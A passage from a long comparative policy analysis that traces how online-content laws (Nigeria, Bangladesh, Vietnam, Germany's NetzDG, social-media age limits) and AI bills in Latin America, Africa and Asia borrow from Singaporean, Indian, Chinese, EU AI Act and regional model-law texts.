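Musa did not deny the resemblance. In TheCable's *From title to content, Nigeria's 'social media bill' is a 'replica'*, he argues that laws are public documents and that countries with similar problems inevitably draw on one another's laws. According to *An attempt to gag the media* (2020), a report by the press freedom group CPJ, Musa named Britain, the EU and the United Arab Emirates as guides alongside Singapore. The British influence is clear in a clause on online content that "threatens our way of life in Nigeria", which takes most of its wording from the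 British government's Online Harms White Paper of April 2019.

In the version of the bill that the Nigerian policy group PLAC describes in *Protection from Internet Falsehoods, Manipulations and Other Related Matters Bill, 2019* (2020), the main difference from Singapore's act is that the police give the orders instead of ministers. Anyone who objects must first ask the police to change the order, and can go to court only if the police refuse. PLAC points out that the police could block an appeal by never replying. Singapore's act has the same rule, but the minister's two-day deadline to answer is in separate regulations, so a drafter who copies only the act would omit it.

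Another version of the bill, probably a later revision, requires a court to approve the orders. The Senate passed the bill at second reading on 20 November 2019, amid strong public opposition, but it never became law. In 2022 Nigeria's IT agency used a code of practice to require large platforms to register locally and meet deadlines for removing content.

### Bangladesh's draft and India's IT Rules

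Bangladesh's telecoms regulator published a draft regulation for online platforms in February 2022. In *Internet Impact Brief*, Biyani, De Guzman and colleagues (2022) found that much of it mirrored the IT Rules India had issued a year earlier. Both texts require messaging services to identify the "first originator" of a message, the person who first sent it.

| Subject | India's 2021 Rules | Bangladesh's 2022 draft |
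|---|---|---|
| Tracing the first originator | Messaging platforms with more than 5 million users | Messaging platforms of any size |
| If that person is abroad | The first sender inside India counts instead | The first sender inside Bangladesh counts instead |
| Removing content after a government order | Within 36 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Keeping removed content for investigators | 180 days | 180 days |
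| Compliance officer living in the country | Platforms with more than 5 million users | Social media platforms of any size |
| Protection from liability for users' posts | Yes, if the platform follows the Rules | None |

The last row matters most. India's IT Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and a company that breaks the Rules can lose that protection. Bangladesh's draft copied the requirements without the protection, so they became freestanding duties, with fines of up to about $35 million and prison terms of up to five years. The draft's definition of an intermediary, which covers businesses from telecoms companies to cyber cafes, closely follows the one in India's IT Act, so the drafters had probably seen the statute that contains the missing protection.

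The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and campaigners, warned in *Concerns About Draft Content Regulation in Bangladesh* (2022) that without the size threshold, small local firms would face duties that India had reserved for the largest platforms. It also found incomplete clauses and passages that ignored differences between the two legal systems. The lawyer Shahzeb Mahmood called the draft "substantially copied" in The Daily Star's *A deep dive into proposed online content regulations*. Mahmood was also one of Biyani's co-authors, so his assessment is not independent of Biyani's.

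Bangladesh's drafters also added local material. Platforms would have to prohibit posts against the country's liberation war "and its spirit", as well as its national figures, anthem and flag. The draft would give platforms twice as long to remove content as India's rules do, so the drafters did not always choose the harshest option.

There is little sign that Bangladesh's drafters learned from India's experience. The Bombay High Court had suspended the main parts of India's ethics code for digital media in August 2021, but the Bangladeshi draft still contained a similar code six months later. The Daily Star's *Stakeholders' consultation mostly ignored in final draft of social media, OTT regulation* reported that the drafting committee had not even discussed some of the main objections. The final draft also gave the government indemnity for its actions, according to The Daily Star's *BTRC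 draft rules on OTT*. The regulator submitted the draft to the High Court, but the regulation does not seem to have taken effect.

### Vietnam's law and China's

The evidence of copying is weaker for Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law, even though many critics called it a copy of China's. In The Vietnamese's *Vietnam's Cybersecurity Draft Law* (2017), a comparison of China's law with Vietnam's fourth draft finds seven close similarities, including these:

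| Subject | China's law | Vietnam's fourth draft |
|---|---|---|
| Systems vital to national security | Article 31 | Article 9, with a longer list of sectors |
| Users must give their real identity | Article 24 | Article 47 |
| Personal data must stay in the country | Article 37 | Articles 34 and 48 |
| Companies must help the security services | Article 28 | Articles 45 to 47 |
| The state reviews purchases of sensitive equipment | Article 35 | Articles 11, 16 and 48 |

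The article acknowledges that it has no proof of copying. It uses an English translation of the Chinese law, so it can show that the two laws share duties but not that they share wording. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security, which wrote the draft, said it had studied laws from China, Japan, the Czech Republic, South Korea and the United States. Chinese influence is possible, because the ministry set up its drafting team in March 2017, four months after China passed its law. But the ministry could not have learned from the Chinese law's results, because it submitted its proposal only five days after that law took effect.

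The press freedom group RSF overstated China's influence when it called Vietnam's final law largely a "copy-and-paste version" of China's. *Comparative Cybersecurity Law in Socialist Asia* (Bui and Lee, 2023) agrees that China's law spread to Vietnam, but gives more weight to what the two states already shared, such as one-party rule and an official view of rights as something the state grants. This is another form of the common-ancestor problem, except that the common source is similar institutions rather than an older text. Some of the vaguest Vietnamese offences are also local. *Human Right Concerns in Vietnam's Cybersecurity Law* (Nguyen, Bui and Phung, 2022) notes that Vietnam had long used the language of propaganda against the Socialist Republic to jail activists and journalists.

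Vietnam's law also serves a different purpose from China's. China blocks Facebook, Google and YouTube and has domestic replacements for them. Vietnam has no comparable firewall, so Bui and Lee argue that its rules must tolerate more freedom online. China's data storage requirement applied to operators of critical infrastructure, while Article 26 of Vietnam's law covers the much wider group of companies that offer online services to people in Vietnam, including foreign platforms, which must also open a local office.

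In practice, Vietnam retreated from part of this. A decree of August 2022 requires foreign companies to store data locally only if they work in certain sectors, somebody has used their service to break the law, and they have failed to cooperate with the ministry. A new law replaced the 2018 law in July 2026. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues New Cybersecurity Law* (2025), it combines the 2018 text with a 2015 law on information security and keeps a ban on propaganda against the state.

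### Was Germany's platform law a global prototype?

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large social networks to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a user's complaint, and most other illegal posts within seven days. Justitia, a Danish think tank, argued in *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019) that the act had become a prototype for online censorship. It counted 13 countries that had adopted or proposed broadly similar rules, and in 2020 it raised the count to 25. Its main test of similarity was whether a law made platforms liable for failing to remove users' illegal content.

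That criterion identifies a resemblance in policy, and a country could meet it without anybody there having read the German act. A stricter test is whether a law shares the act's more arbitrary choices, such as its threshold of two million users. Three of the most discussed examples give different results:

| Feature | Germany (2017) | Russian bill (2017) | Turkey (2020) | Singapore (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
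| Platforms covered | Over 2 million registered users | Over 2 million registered users | Over 1 million daily users | Any size |
| Who triggers removal | Users | Users | Users, courts and officials | Ministers |
| Deadline | 24 hours or seven days | 24 hours | 48 hours to answer a user | Set in each order |
| Highest fine for a company | €50 million | 50 million roubles | 40 million lira for having no local representative | S$1 million, plus daily fines |

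The Russian bill is a clear case of copying. It reused the numbers two million, 24 and 50 million, even though 50 million roubles was worth less than €1 million. But in December 2020 Russia enacted a social media law with a different threshold, 500,000 daily users.

Turkey borrowed selectively from Germany's act. Ruling-party politicians cited the act, and the Turkish law, like the German one, requires reports every six months. The Turkish law also requires local data storage and lets authorities slow traffic to a platform that doesn't comply by up to 90%.

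Singapore passes Justitia's test but fails the stricter one. Officials there discussed the German act while preparing their own, but they copied little of it. In Germany a company judged users' complaints against existing criminal law, whereas in Singapore a minister decides what is false. Vietnam is also on Justitia's list, although critics usually describe its law as a copy of China's. Justitia's totals are therefore better read as counting countries that are moving in the same direction than countries that imitated Germany.

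Citing another country's law still matters politically, because a government accused of censorship can reply that a respected democracy does the same. Its critics then have to explain how two technical statutes differ.

### What governments took and what they left out

Requirements to remove content by a deadline and to appoint a local representative spread most easily. Like the simplest data protection rights, they require few resources to enact. They also give the state leverage over companies based abroad, because it can fine or arrest an employee who lives in the country. The Vietnamese and Turkish laws also require data localisation, which means storing data inside the country, but the Nigerian bill does not, and it is not among the main duties in the Bangladeshi draft. Data localisation is expensive for companies, and a small country that requires it may lose services.

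Countries that borrowed platform rules were more likely to drop limits on the state than other provisions. Germany's act tied removals to a list of existing crimes, and authorities needed a court to rule a post illegal before they could fine a company for leaving it up. Venezuela's 2017 law against hatred, another of Justitia's examples, gave platforms six hours to remove hateful messages and did not define hatred narrowly. Bangladesh's draft did not provide for independent review of removal orders or let users appeal.

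But weak safeguards are not always a sign of selective copying, because some sources had few safeguards to begin with. Singapore's act already gave ministers the first decision and courts only narrow grounds to overturn it. China's law had no strong system of judicial review for Vietnam to leave out. One version of Nigeria's bill even added a judge that Singapore's act lacked. The German and Indian examples are better evidence of selective copying, because their sources contained protections that the copies left out.

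### Did authoritarian states export these rules?

*Cybersecurity with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) argues that China spreads its norms of internet control through bilateral agreements that also cover digital development, often with Chinese technology companies as partners. It finds that these norms were pivotal in Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam. If so, Chinese officials were supplying rules as well as setting an example.

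The rival view is that governments already know what they want and look abroad for wording and excuses. The timing supports this view, since three countries began work on their rules before the foreign ones were final. Nigerian senators debated a bill against false posts in 2015, more than three years before Singapore passed its own act. The Global Network Initiative notes that in January 2021 Bangladesh's High Court told officials to write rules for online content, a month before India issued its own. Vietnam's National Assembly put a cybersecurity law on its agenda in July 2016, when China's was still a draft.

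The choice of sources supports the same conclusion. Two of them, Germany and India, are electoral democracies, and Nigeria's senator combined Singaporean and British texts without any known encouragement from either government. A general defended Vietnam's 2018 law by pointing to the White House's National Cyber Strategy and an Australian act, but Nguyen and colleagues object that neither text has a comparable purpose. The American strategy came out in September 2018, three months after Vietnam passed its law, so it could only have served to justify the law afterward.

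China could plausibly have exported its platform rules to Vietnam and Pakistan, which cooperate closely with it. But a cooperation agreement shows only that officials had access to Chinese ideas. It would take drafts or minutes to show that those ideas changed the law. On the present evidence, domestic demand explains the rules in Nigeria, Bangladesh and Vietnam better than Chinese export does.

Data from sub-Saharan Africa complicate that conclusion. Schumann (2025), in *Legalizing control*, collected 360 internet laws and regulations from 44 countries, covering 2000 to 2022, and used civil society groups' reports to identify the potentially restrictive ones. Governments were more likely to pass a restrictive rule when such rules were already widespread in their region. Unrest at home or nearby did not predict new restrictive rules. Schumann concludes that governments restrict digital rights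 preventively, outside periods of political crisis.

The regional pattern suggests that neighbours' choices matter, which counts against a purely domestic explanation, but it doesn't show that neighbours supplied the text. As with Berliner's information laws, a shared model law could be the cause, and campaign groups may monitor some regions more closely than others. Neighbours may also influence whether a government acts, while the wording comes from a distant country. Nigeria's bill came from Singapore, and a study of regional clusters could not have traced it.

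### Minimum ages for social media

Minimum ages for social media spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. Australia passed the best-known law in November 2024, and from 10 December 2025 platforms had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

Malaysia's communications minister announced a social media ban for under-16s in November 2025, and said the government was studying how Australia and other countries would enforce theirs. The Australian ban had not yet started, so Malaysia could study its design but not its effects. This looks like emulation, along with some useful study of the technical side of enforcement.

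Brazil's law of September 2025 instead lets under-16s keep their accounts if the accounts are linked to a parent's. The bill dated from 2022, before Australia's law existed, and Congress passed it soon after an influencer's video about the sexualisation of children online caused a public outcry. A domestic scandal explains the timing, as it does for Brazil's data protection law.

Indonesia adopted its own rules in March 2025, which set age limits according to how risky a platform is, and began removing under-16s from high-risk platforms a year later. By then Australia had reported that companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Indonesian officials could have learned from this that large platforms would comply, but not whether the children had opened new accounts, moved to less regulated services or become any safer. Even the later adopters were therefore acting mostly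 on the hope that the policy worked.

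## How much of the AI bills in Latin America, Africa and Asia comes from the EU AI Act?

Several of the largest AI bills in Latin America follow the EU's model, but most AI legislation in the region is much narrower than the EU's AI Act, and some clauses that look European came from elsewhere. Lawyers and journalists usually trace the new AI bills to the EU alone. In June 2026 the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Latin America was following the EU's model, and quoted a lawyer in Santiago, Jose Luis Ambrosy, who called the region's approach "inspired by Europe".

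*Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026) counts 716 AI laws, rules and proposals in 23 countries and territories as of July 2026. Only 109 (15%) are general AI laws or bills, the kind that could copy the EU AI Act as a whole. Another 268 deal with AI in one area, for example by changing the criminal code. The rest authorise particular uses of AI or cover it inside a law about something else.

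More than four-fifths of the 716 items in the database date from 2023 or later, but the EU did not adopt its Act until mid-2024. Access Now's *Radiografía normativa* (2024) already covered bills from eight Latin American countries in February 2024. Drafters could read the European Commission's proposal from April 2021, so the dates don't rule out European influence, but they suggest that ChatGPT's arrival affected the timing more than the Act did. Gutiérrez called the increase a "tsunami" that had not let up. The database records 206 new items in 2025 and only 26 in the first half of 2026, so either the increase has slowed sharply or recent bills are missing.

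### Which parts of the Act can a drafter copy?

The Act has 113 articles and thirteen annexes, but a drafter can copy one of its main parts without the others. In the table, a provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Part | Main content |
|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions |
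| Banned uses | Eight practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and building face databases from images scraped off the internet |
| High-risk list | Safety parts of regulated products, and eight areas including hiring, education, policing and migration |
| Providers' duties | Risk management, sound training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity |
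| Deployers' duties | Human oversight and monitoring; public bodies and some companies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| General-purpose models | Documentation and copyright rules, with testing and incident reports for the most capable models |
| Fines | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses, and less for other breaches |

Governments can also copy the EU AI Act's exceptions. The Act lets police use live facial recognition to look for kidnapping victims, for instance, or for suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A provider whose system is on the high-risk list can avoid most of the duties by deciding that the system poses no significant risk, though it must document that decision and register the system.

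González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios (2025) criticise both features in *Gobernanza global de la IA*, a study for a free-expression centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires. To map the world's main AI rules and find out whether Latin American countries had replicated any identifiable model, they compared the reach, legal form, approach and implementation of texts, binding or not, that explicitly aimed to set rules for AI. They found a clear trend towards regulating AI by risk, with human rights in second place, and expect the first binding texts, above all the EU's, to become models for later ones.

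The comparison covers eight international and regional bodies and three countries (the United States, China and Britain) but no national bill from Latin America, so it can't tell us how much of the region's bills comes from the EU AI Act. It does help rule out weak evidence. The G7's principles, the Council of Europe's AI convention and American guidelines also take a risk-based approach, so a bill that regulates by risk isn't necessarily based on the Act.

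A similar definition of AI is also weak evidence of borrowing from the EU AI Act, because the EU took most of its wording from the definition the OECD revised in 2023. A drafter who writes that a system infers "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" could have taken the phrase from either text. The EU includes autonomy and the ability to adapt after deployment in the same sentence, while the OECD mentions them in a separate one, so the placement of these terms in a bill can help show which text its drafters used.

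### The bills and laws side by side

| Text | Latest known status | Levels of risk | Match with the Act | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, bill 2338 | Senate passed it in December 2024; Chamber of Deputies still debating it in October 2026 | Excessive, high | Duties for high-risk systems; police exceptions | Payment for copyrighted material; lower fines |
| Chile, general AI bill | Stalled; government has announced a new text | Unacceptable, high, limited, none | Overall structure | Civil code governs liability for damage |
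| Colombia, Bill 025 of 2026 | Before the House of Representatives in August 2026 | Article 5 sets the categories | Impact assessments, human oversight, deployers' duties | A ministry decides what joins the high-risk list |
| Peru, 2023 law and 2025 regulation | In force; duties start between 2026 and 2030 | Undue, high, acceptable | Banned and high-risk uses | Impact analysis voluntary for companies |
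| Vietnam, 2025 AI law | In force since March 2026 | High, medium, low | Definition of an AI system | Definition of AI matches South Korea's |
| Kenya, 2023 robotics and AI bill | A separate AI bill followed in 2026 | Five principles instead of levels | Little beyond the principles | Licences and a professional society |

Ethiopia is missing from the table because it has introduced an AI strategy or draft policy rather than a bill. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists it among 13 African countries that had introduced such documents by July 2025. These documents are soft law, so they contain no duties or fines to compare with the Act's.

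### Brazil copied a European draft

The Act's wording is most clearly visible in Brazil's bill 2338. A commission of jurists finished the original text in December 2022, a year and a half before the EU adopted its Act. Their text defined AI as a system "designed to infer how to achieve a given set of objectives" using "machine learning and/or logic and knowledge representation". EU governments were then negotiating a version in which a system "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" using "machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge based approaches". The shared wording, down to "and/or", makes it very likely that the jurists consulted a European draft. The EU later dropped the list of techniques, and so did Brazil's Senate.

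In the Brazilian Senate's version, a system's outputs can influence "the virtual, physical or real environment", although a physical environment is also a real one. The OECD's 2019 definition used "real or virtual environments" and its 2023 revision used "physical or virtual environments", so somebody apparently added the new word without deleting the old one. Like the ITU's faulty phrase about exceeding an excuse, this redundancy helps to trace copying, since any later bill that repeats it probably derives from Brazil's.

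Other parts of Brazil's bill follow the Act's design but change the details. Like the Act, the bill bans live facial recognition in public, with exceptions for the police. One exception covers people caught committing a crime that carries more than two years in prison, a lower threshold than the EU's four. Shortly before passing the bill, senators removed social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list. The EU's list also omits them, which González Mama and colleagues find striking given how much these systems shape what people read.

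Brazil's AI bill has the same low caps on fines as the country's 2018 data protection law, so a foreign developer with a small Brazilian business would risk far less under it than under the EU AI Act.

Brazil's bill would also make AI companies pay for the copyrighted material they use, whereas the Act only requires developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The payment clause was still in dispute in August 2026, when a council that advises Congress debated whether AI companies should pay journalists and other content producers, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026).

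Brazil's AI bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since the Senate passed it. The Chamber's president delayed the vote because deputies were still drafting their own text and needed to negotiate with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July, Congress had put the vote off until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

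### Looser copies in Chile, Colombia and Peru

In 2024 Chile's government intervened in a bill that members of Congress had started, and proposed a text that largely adopted the EU AI Act's structure. Okolo and Raji list the proposed text's four risk levels as unacceptable, high, limited and no risk. The Act's articles ban some uses, regulate others as high-risk and add a few transparency duties, but they contain no four-level scale. The scale from "unacceptable" to "minimal" risk comes from the European Commission's explanations of the Act, so Chile's drafters may have worked partly from a summary.

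Gutiérrez and Hurtado report that Danielle Zaror of the University of Chile criticized the bill as an example of the danger of importing foreign rules. Zaror objected that its definition of AI is too broad and that it leaves liability for damage to the general rules of the civil code, which overlap with special regimes such as the one for traffic accidents. Both objections may be right, but neither problem originated with the EU. The definition came from the OECD, and the EU AI Act has no clause on compensation for drafters to copy.

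President José Antonio Kast's government does not want to proceed with the current bill. It has announced a new version but had not disclosed its contents by July 2026. Zaror found little enthusiasm for the bill in any party.

Colombia's Bill 025 is newer. The governing party introduced it shortly before leaving office in August 2026, so its sponsors no longer control the ministries that would have to carry it out. In *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, Arias Rivera (2026) argues that the bill reproduces the Act's design without the institutions behind it. The article compares duties and institutions, not wording, so "copy" means a similar design.

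Arias Rivera doubts that an executive body should have as much discretion as Article 5 gives the science ministry. As the national AI authority, the ministry can update the list of high-risk uses by "a reasoned administrative act" after public consultation. But this is one of the bill's more European features, because the Commission can also add uses to the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The European Parliament or the Council can block such an addition, so a closer copy would give Colombia's Congress a similar veto.

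Peru's 2023 law was the first in Latin America to deal specifically with promoting AI. It is short and contains no concrete duties. The parts that resemble the EU AI Act came in a regulation of September 2025, which bans uses of "undue risk" and restricts high-risk ones, including, as in the Act, AI for hiring or dismissing workers. Public bodies must carry out an impact analysis, but for companies it is optional. This partly resembles the Act, whose assessment of fundamental rights also falls mainly on public bodies and companies that provide public services. A larger difference is that Peru's lead authority cannot inspect or fine private companies.

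Peru's draft of November 2024 placed heavier demands on companies than the final text does. Gianfranco Mejía, a Peruvian academic, thought those demands went beyond what a law written to promote AI could support. He expects companies to make the same argument in court against the duties that remain.

### African proposals and Vietnam's mixture

Okolo and Raji compare AI strategies, guides and bills from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific with the EU's AI Act and the OECD's principles. They judge the Latin American bills closest to the Act. The African Union's strategy shares some of the Act's language but groups risks by type of harm, including environmental damage and threats to African values. Much of the comparison covers principles and risk categories, and it relies heavily on published summaries of national bills, so it can show that the designs are similar, but not whether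 anyone copied the text.

Kenya's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023 has little in common with the EU AI Act. It would require licences and create a society to promote ethical AI and robotics, which is closer to how a country regulates engineers than to how the EU regulates products. Its five principles, which include privacy and accountability, are too common to show where they came from. Kenya's newer AI bill is a separate proposal, so the 2023 text doesn't indicate what parliament will enact.

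Nigeria's House of Representatives combined four AI bills, which passed their second reading in December 2024. The one that Okolo and Raji describe in detail requires risk assessments but doesn't divide systems into risk levels, which they consider a weakness compared with the EU AI Act. The omission also suggests that the drafters weren't following the Act closely, since most summaries of it mention the risk levels first.

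Like Kazakhstan, Vietnam has already enacted a general AI law. Its definition of an AI system includes autonomy and adaptation after deployment, as the EU's does. But the law defines AI itself as the electronic performance of human intellectual abilities, which it lists as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and understanding language. South Korea's AI act, passed a year earlier, lists the same five abilities in the same order and also refers to performing them electronically. Vietnam's drafters almost certainly used the Korean text, directly or through another document. This part of a law that commentators describe as European is therefore South–South borrowing, even though South Korea is a rich country.

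An earlier draft of Vietnam's AI law had four levels of risk, with "unacceptable" as the highest, as popular summaries of the EU AI Act do. The final law has three levels and lists prohibited acts separately, which is closer to how the Act itself treats prohibitions.

### Did Brazil's neighbours copy Brazil?

European AI rules could have reached other Latin American countries through Brazil, as European data protection rules reached other West African countries through Senegal. Brazil's bill was public by May 2023, before Chile's government text, Peru's regulation and Colombia's bill. Brazil is also the region's largest country, and its drafters had already adapted European ideas to a Latin American legal system.

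The vocabulary suggests that other Latin American countries drew directly on the European material rather than on Brazil's bill. Chile's bill and a Mexican bill of 2024 both refer to "unacceptable" risk, the usual European term, while Brazil's refers to "excessive" risk. Peru's term, "undue" risk, matches neither. Brazil's most distinctive clause, on paying for copyrighted material, does not appear in the accounts of the Chilean, Peruvian or Colombian texts. The Mexican bill has a different rule, which requires the consent of rights holders before anyone trains a model on their work.

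Language also makes it easier to borrow directly from the EU. A drafter in Bogotá can paste from the EU's Spanish text of the Act, while Brazil's bill exists officially only in Portuguese. A law in force also carries more authority than a bill that has gone almost two years without a vote. Brazil's influence may be easier to find in Portuguese-speaking Africa, where campaigners welcomed Brazil's 2011 information law as a model, although the EU's Act is available in Portuguese too.

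This evidence is weak because it rests on a few terms and on descriptions of the bills. A drafter could have copied a Brazilian clause and replaced "excessive" with the better-known "unacceptable". Searching the bills of Brazil's neighbours for "virtual, physical or real" would be a quick first test for such copying.

Borrowing between neighbours may be easier to find in narrower laws, because the Act has no text to copy for many of them. Peru and Colombia both passed laws in 2025 that increase the penalty for certain crimes when somebody uses AI to commit them. Mejía considers Colombia's version more clearly written, so the two at least differ in drafting. Chile's Congress is considering making it a crime to impersonate a person's voice or image with AI. It is also considering a bill on children's use of social media, which Gutiérrez and Hurtado compare with Australia's law.

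These narrow laws also pass more easily. Peru's and Colombia's laws on AI crimes are already in force, and Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld the Colombian law in July 2026. Most of the general bills are still pending. European influence therefore looks greater if measured by bills introduced than by laws in force.

### Almada's case for limited influence

*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) predicted that the Act would influence other countries' laws, but less than the GDPR had. It starts from the five conditions in Bradford's theory of the Brussels Effect. The EU must have a market that companies want to enter, the capacity to regulate it and unusually strict rules. Regulation must also have little effect on demand for the product, and companies must find it hard to make separate versions for Europe and elsewhere.

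AI meets these conditions only in part. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights. Almada argues that other countries can therefore pass stricter laws, and that a company that follows the Act may not comply with them. Many countries also lack the technical and legal expertise to apply the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Almada calls obstacles like these "friction" and distinguishes them from active resistance. Resistance may come from companies that lobby against European rules instead of for them, or from governments that want digital sovereignty and prefer to write their own rules or follow another ally's.

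Almada describes Brazil's AI bill as inspired by the EU AI Act but with more emphasis on fundamental rights, and the bill's duty to pay for copyrighted material goes further than European law. Chile seems to be resisting the EU's approach, or at least to have lost interest in it. Its general AI bill has stalled while a separate bill on digital sovereignty moves ahead.

Legislators don't need engineers to copy a duty from the EU AI Act into a bill. Almada expected a lack of expertise to prevent some countries from replicating the Act, but bill sponsors in Colombia went ahead anyway. The lack of expertise matters later, when officials have to apply the law.

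Vietnam and Peru fit Almada's prediction less well, because both have enacted rules with recognisably European parts. Yet neither adopted the whole Act, and Vietnam also borrowed from South Korea. So far, the evidence supports a modest version of the prediction. The Act has widely influenced the structure and vocabulary of bills, but has produced few binding duties for companies outside Europe. Comparing it with the GDPR may still be unfair, because the GDPR built on a 1995 directive, and countries had more than twenty years to get used to European data rules before it took effect.

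Companies may be following the Act more readily than parliaments are. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reported research in which nearly half of the companies citing the Act in their governance disclosures had no legal obligation to follow it. This supports the part of the Brussels Effect that works through companies, although a company can cite the Act without applying much of it.

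### When the original changes

The EU began revising the Act before its main duties applied. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and a postponement agreed the following May moved the start of the first high-risk duties to December 2027, 16 months later than planned, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The Commission also proposed simplifications, such as giving medium-sized companies some of the concessions for small ones, and replacing companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments to encourage such training.

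None of this changes laws outside the EU, so some of the copied duties now take effect before the originals. Peru's regulation took effect in January 2026 and phases in its duties from September 2026 to September 2030. Vietnam gives most systems already in use until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance until September 2027. Officials in both countries will have to interpret duties that resemble the EU's before any European regulator has enforced the originals, and companies there will have less European compliance work to reuse.

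Peru has partly avoided the problem of late standards by relying on an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The standard describes how an organisation should manage its AI, which helps a company set up procedures but doesn't determine whether a particular hiring system is accurate enough.

Bills that are still pending can follow the EU's changes, as Brazil's did when the Senate dropped the old list of techniques. The EU's delay may also help the bills' opponents, who can now ask why a poorer country should start before the EU is ready. There is little sign yet that the delay has decided the outcome of any bill. A change of government is enough to explain Chile's retreat, and an election explains much of Brazil's delay.

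A longer-term risk is what Almada calls a regulatory monoculture, in which many laws rely on the same concepts and a change in technology weakens them all at once. The Act's risk categories may already be an example. The Commission designed them before generative AI became common, and participants in the discussion that Gutiérrez and Hurtado report thought they were becoming outdated. Colombia's Article 5 would let the ministry update the high-risk list without waiting for Congress, but new duties or a later starting date would still need another law.

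## Have regional model laws on AI shaped national laws?

Two regional assemblies have each completed a model law on AI that national drafters can start from instead of the EU's AI Act. The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino), which brings together members of national parliaments, completed its text in 2024. The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, adopted its own in April 2025.

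So far, national laws show little sign of either text. Parts of Parlatino's text have reappeared in a recommendation by another regional parliament, but there is no proof that any national law or bill has used it. Kazakhstan's AI law shares a distinctive phrase with the CIS text, but the phrase appeared earlier in Russia's AI strategy.

### Parlatino's list of rights

At a summit in Montevideo in September 2023, Parlatino's committee on education and science decided to write a model law on AI. The *Ley modelo de inteligencia artificial para América Latina y el Caribe* thanks a team of nine. Two worked for UNESCO's science office in Montevideo and a third held a UNESCO chair in Uruguay. The others included members of the Cuban and Uruguayan parliaments, a quantum physicist and a specialist in teaching children in hospital.

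The main sources the text names include UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the European Commission's ethics guidelines, a 2018 declaration on digital rights by the University of Deusto in Bilbao, and the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and other experts agreed at a conference in California in 2017. A footnote credits ChatGPT with a paragraph on weak and strong AI. The text cites a talk by a Chilean senator for its definition of AI, but most of the wording comes from a 2018 policy paper by the European Commission and a page on the European Parliament's website.

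The law has only 13 articles and comes after a longer "conceptual note", which Article 2 makes an inseparable part of the law. A country that enacted the text unchanged would therefore also enact the note, which includes an anecdote about a robot that came third in a local election in Tokyo.

Most of the substance is in Article 5, which lists twenty rights. Sixteen come from the Deusto declaration, and many of these have little to do with AI, such as the right to disconnect from work or to decide what happens to one's online accounts after death. Two rights are more relevant here: the right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made with algorithms, and the right to have a human review any automated decision that affects one's rights and freedoms.

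Parlatino's drafters added the other four rights themselves, including a right to full compensation for damage from AI. Article 10 repeats this right for people who did not consent to the use of AI or were badly informed about it. Neither article identifies who has to pay, so a patient harmed by a hospital's diagnostic software could not tell from the text whether to sue the hospital, the developer or the state.

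Article 6 of Parlatino's model law lets each country choose its own regulator. Article 7 lets the regulator punish infringements, but the law doesn't define any infringements or set penalties. It also has no risk levels, banned uses, duty to label AI-generated content or rules for general-purpose models. The only provision it credits to the EU's AI Act directs authorities to promote codes of conduct that protect vulnerable people, which are voluntary under the Act.

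The model law deals more directly with extreme risks than most bills that follow the EU. Its conceptual note reproduces all 23 Asilomar principles. One calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and another for strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves. Because the note is formally part of the law, so are these principles, but no article requires developers to test anything or report incidents.

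### How a blog post reached the Mercosur Parliament

The Mercosur Parliament is the advisory assembly of South America's main trade bloc. On 27 April 2026, it sent the bloc's highest decision-making body a recommendation that offers member states basic guidelines for legislating on AI (Parlamento del MERCOSUR, *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial*, 2026).

The Mercosur recommendation repeats, almost word for word, a list of five ethical challenges from Parlatino's model law. The list includes the question of whether the manufacturer, the software developer or the owner is responsible when a self-driving car crashes. Parlatino had taken the list from a 2023 blog post by OpenWebinars, an online training company. The recommendation cites only Parlatino, so a legislator who reads it would think that a regional parliament had drawn up the list.

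Some of the copying is in the articles themselves. Article 6 of Parlatino's law leaves the choice of regulator to each country "de acuerdo a su estructura constitucional e institucional" (according to its constitutional and institutional structure). Article 5.2 of the recommendation has the same sentence with "Estado Miembro" (member state) in place of "país" (country), a Jaccard distance of 0.17. The sentence fits badly there, because Article 5.1 calls for an authority to supervise AI in Mercosur as a whole. Article 7.4, on teaching AI in schools, also refers to the "principles and rights" of the recommendation, which contains no list of rights. The same phrase appears in Parlatino's Article 7.4, on the same subject, and Parlatino's law does list rights.

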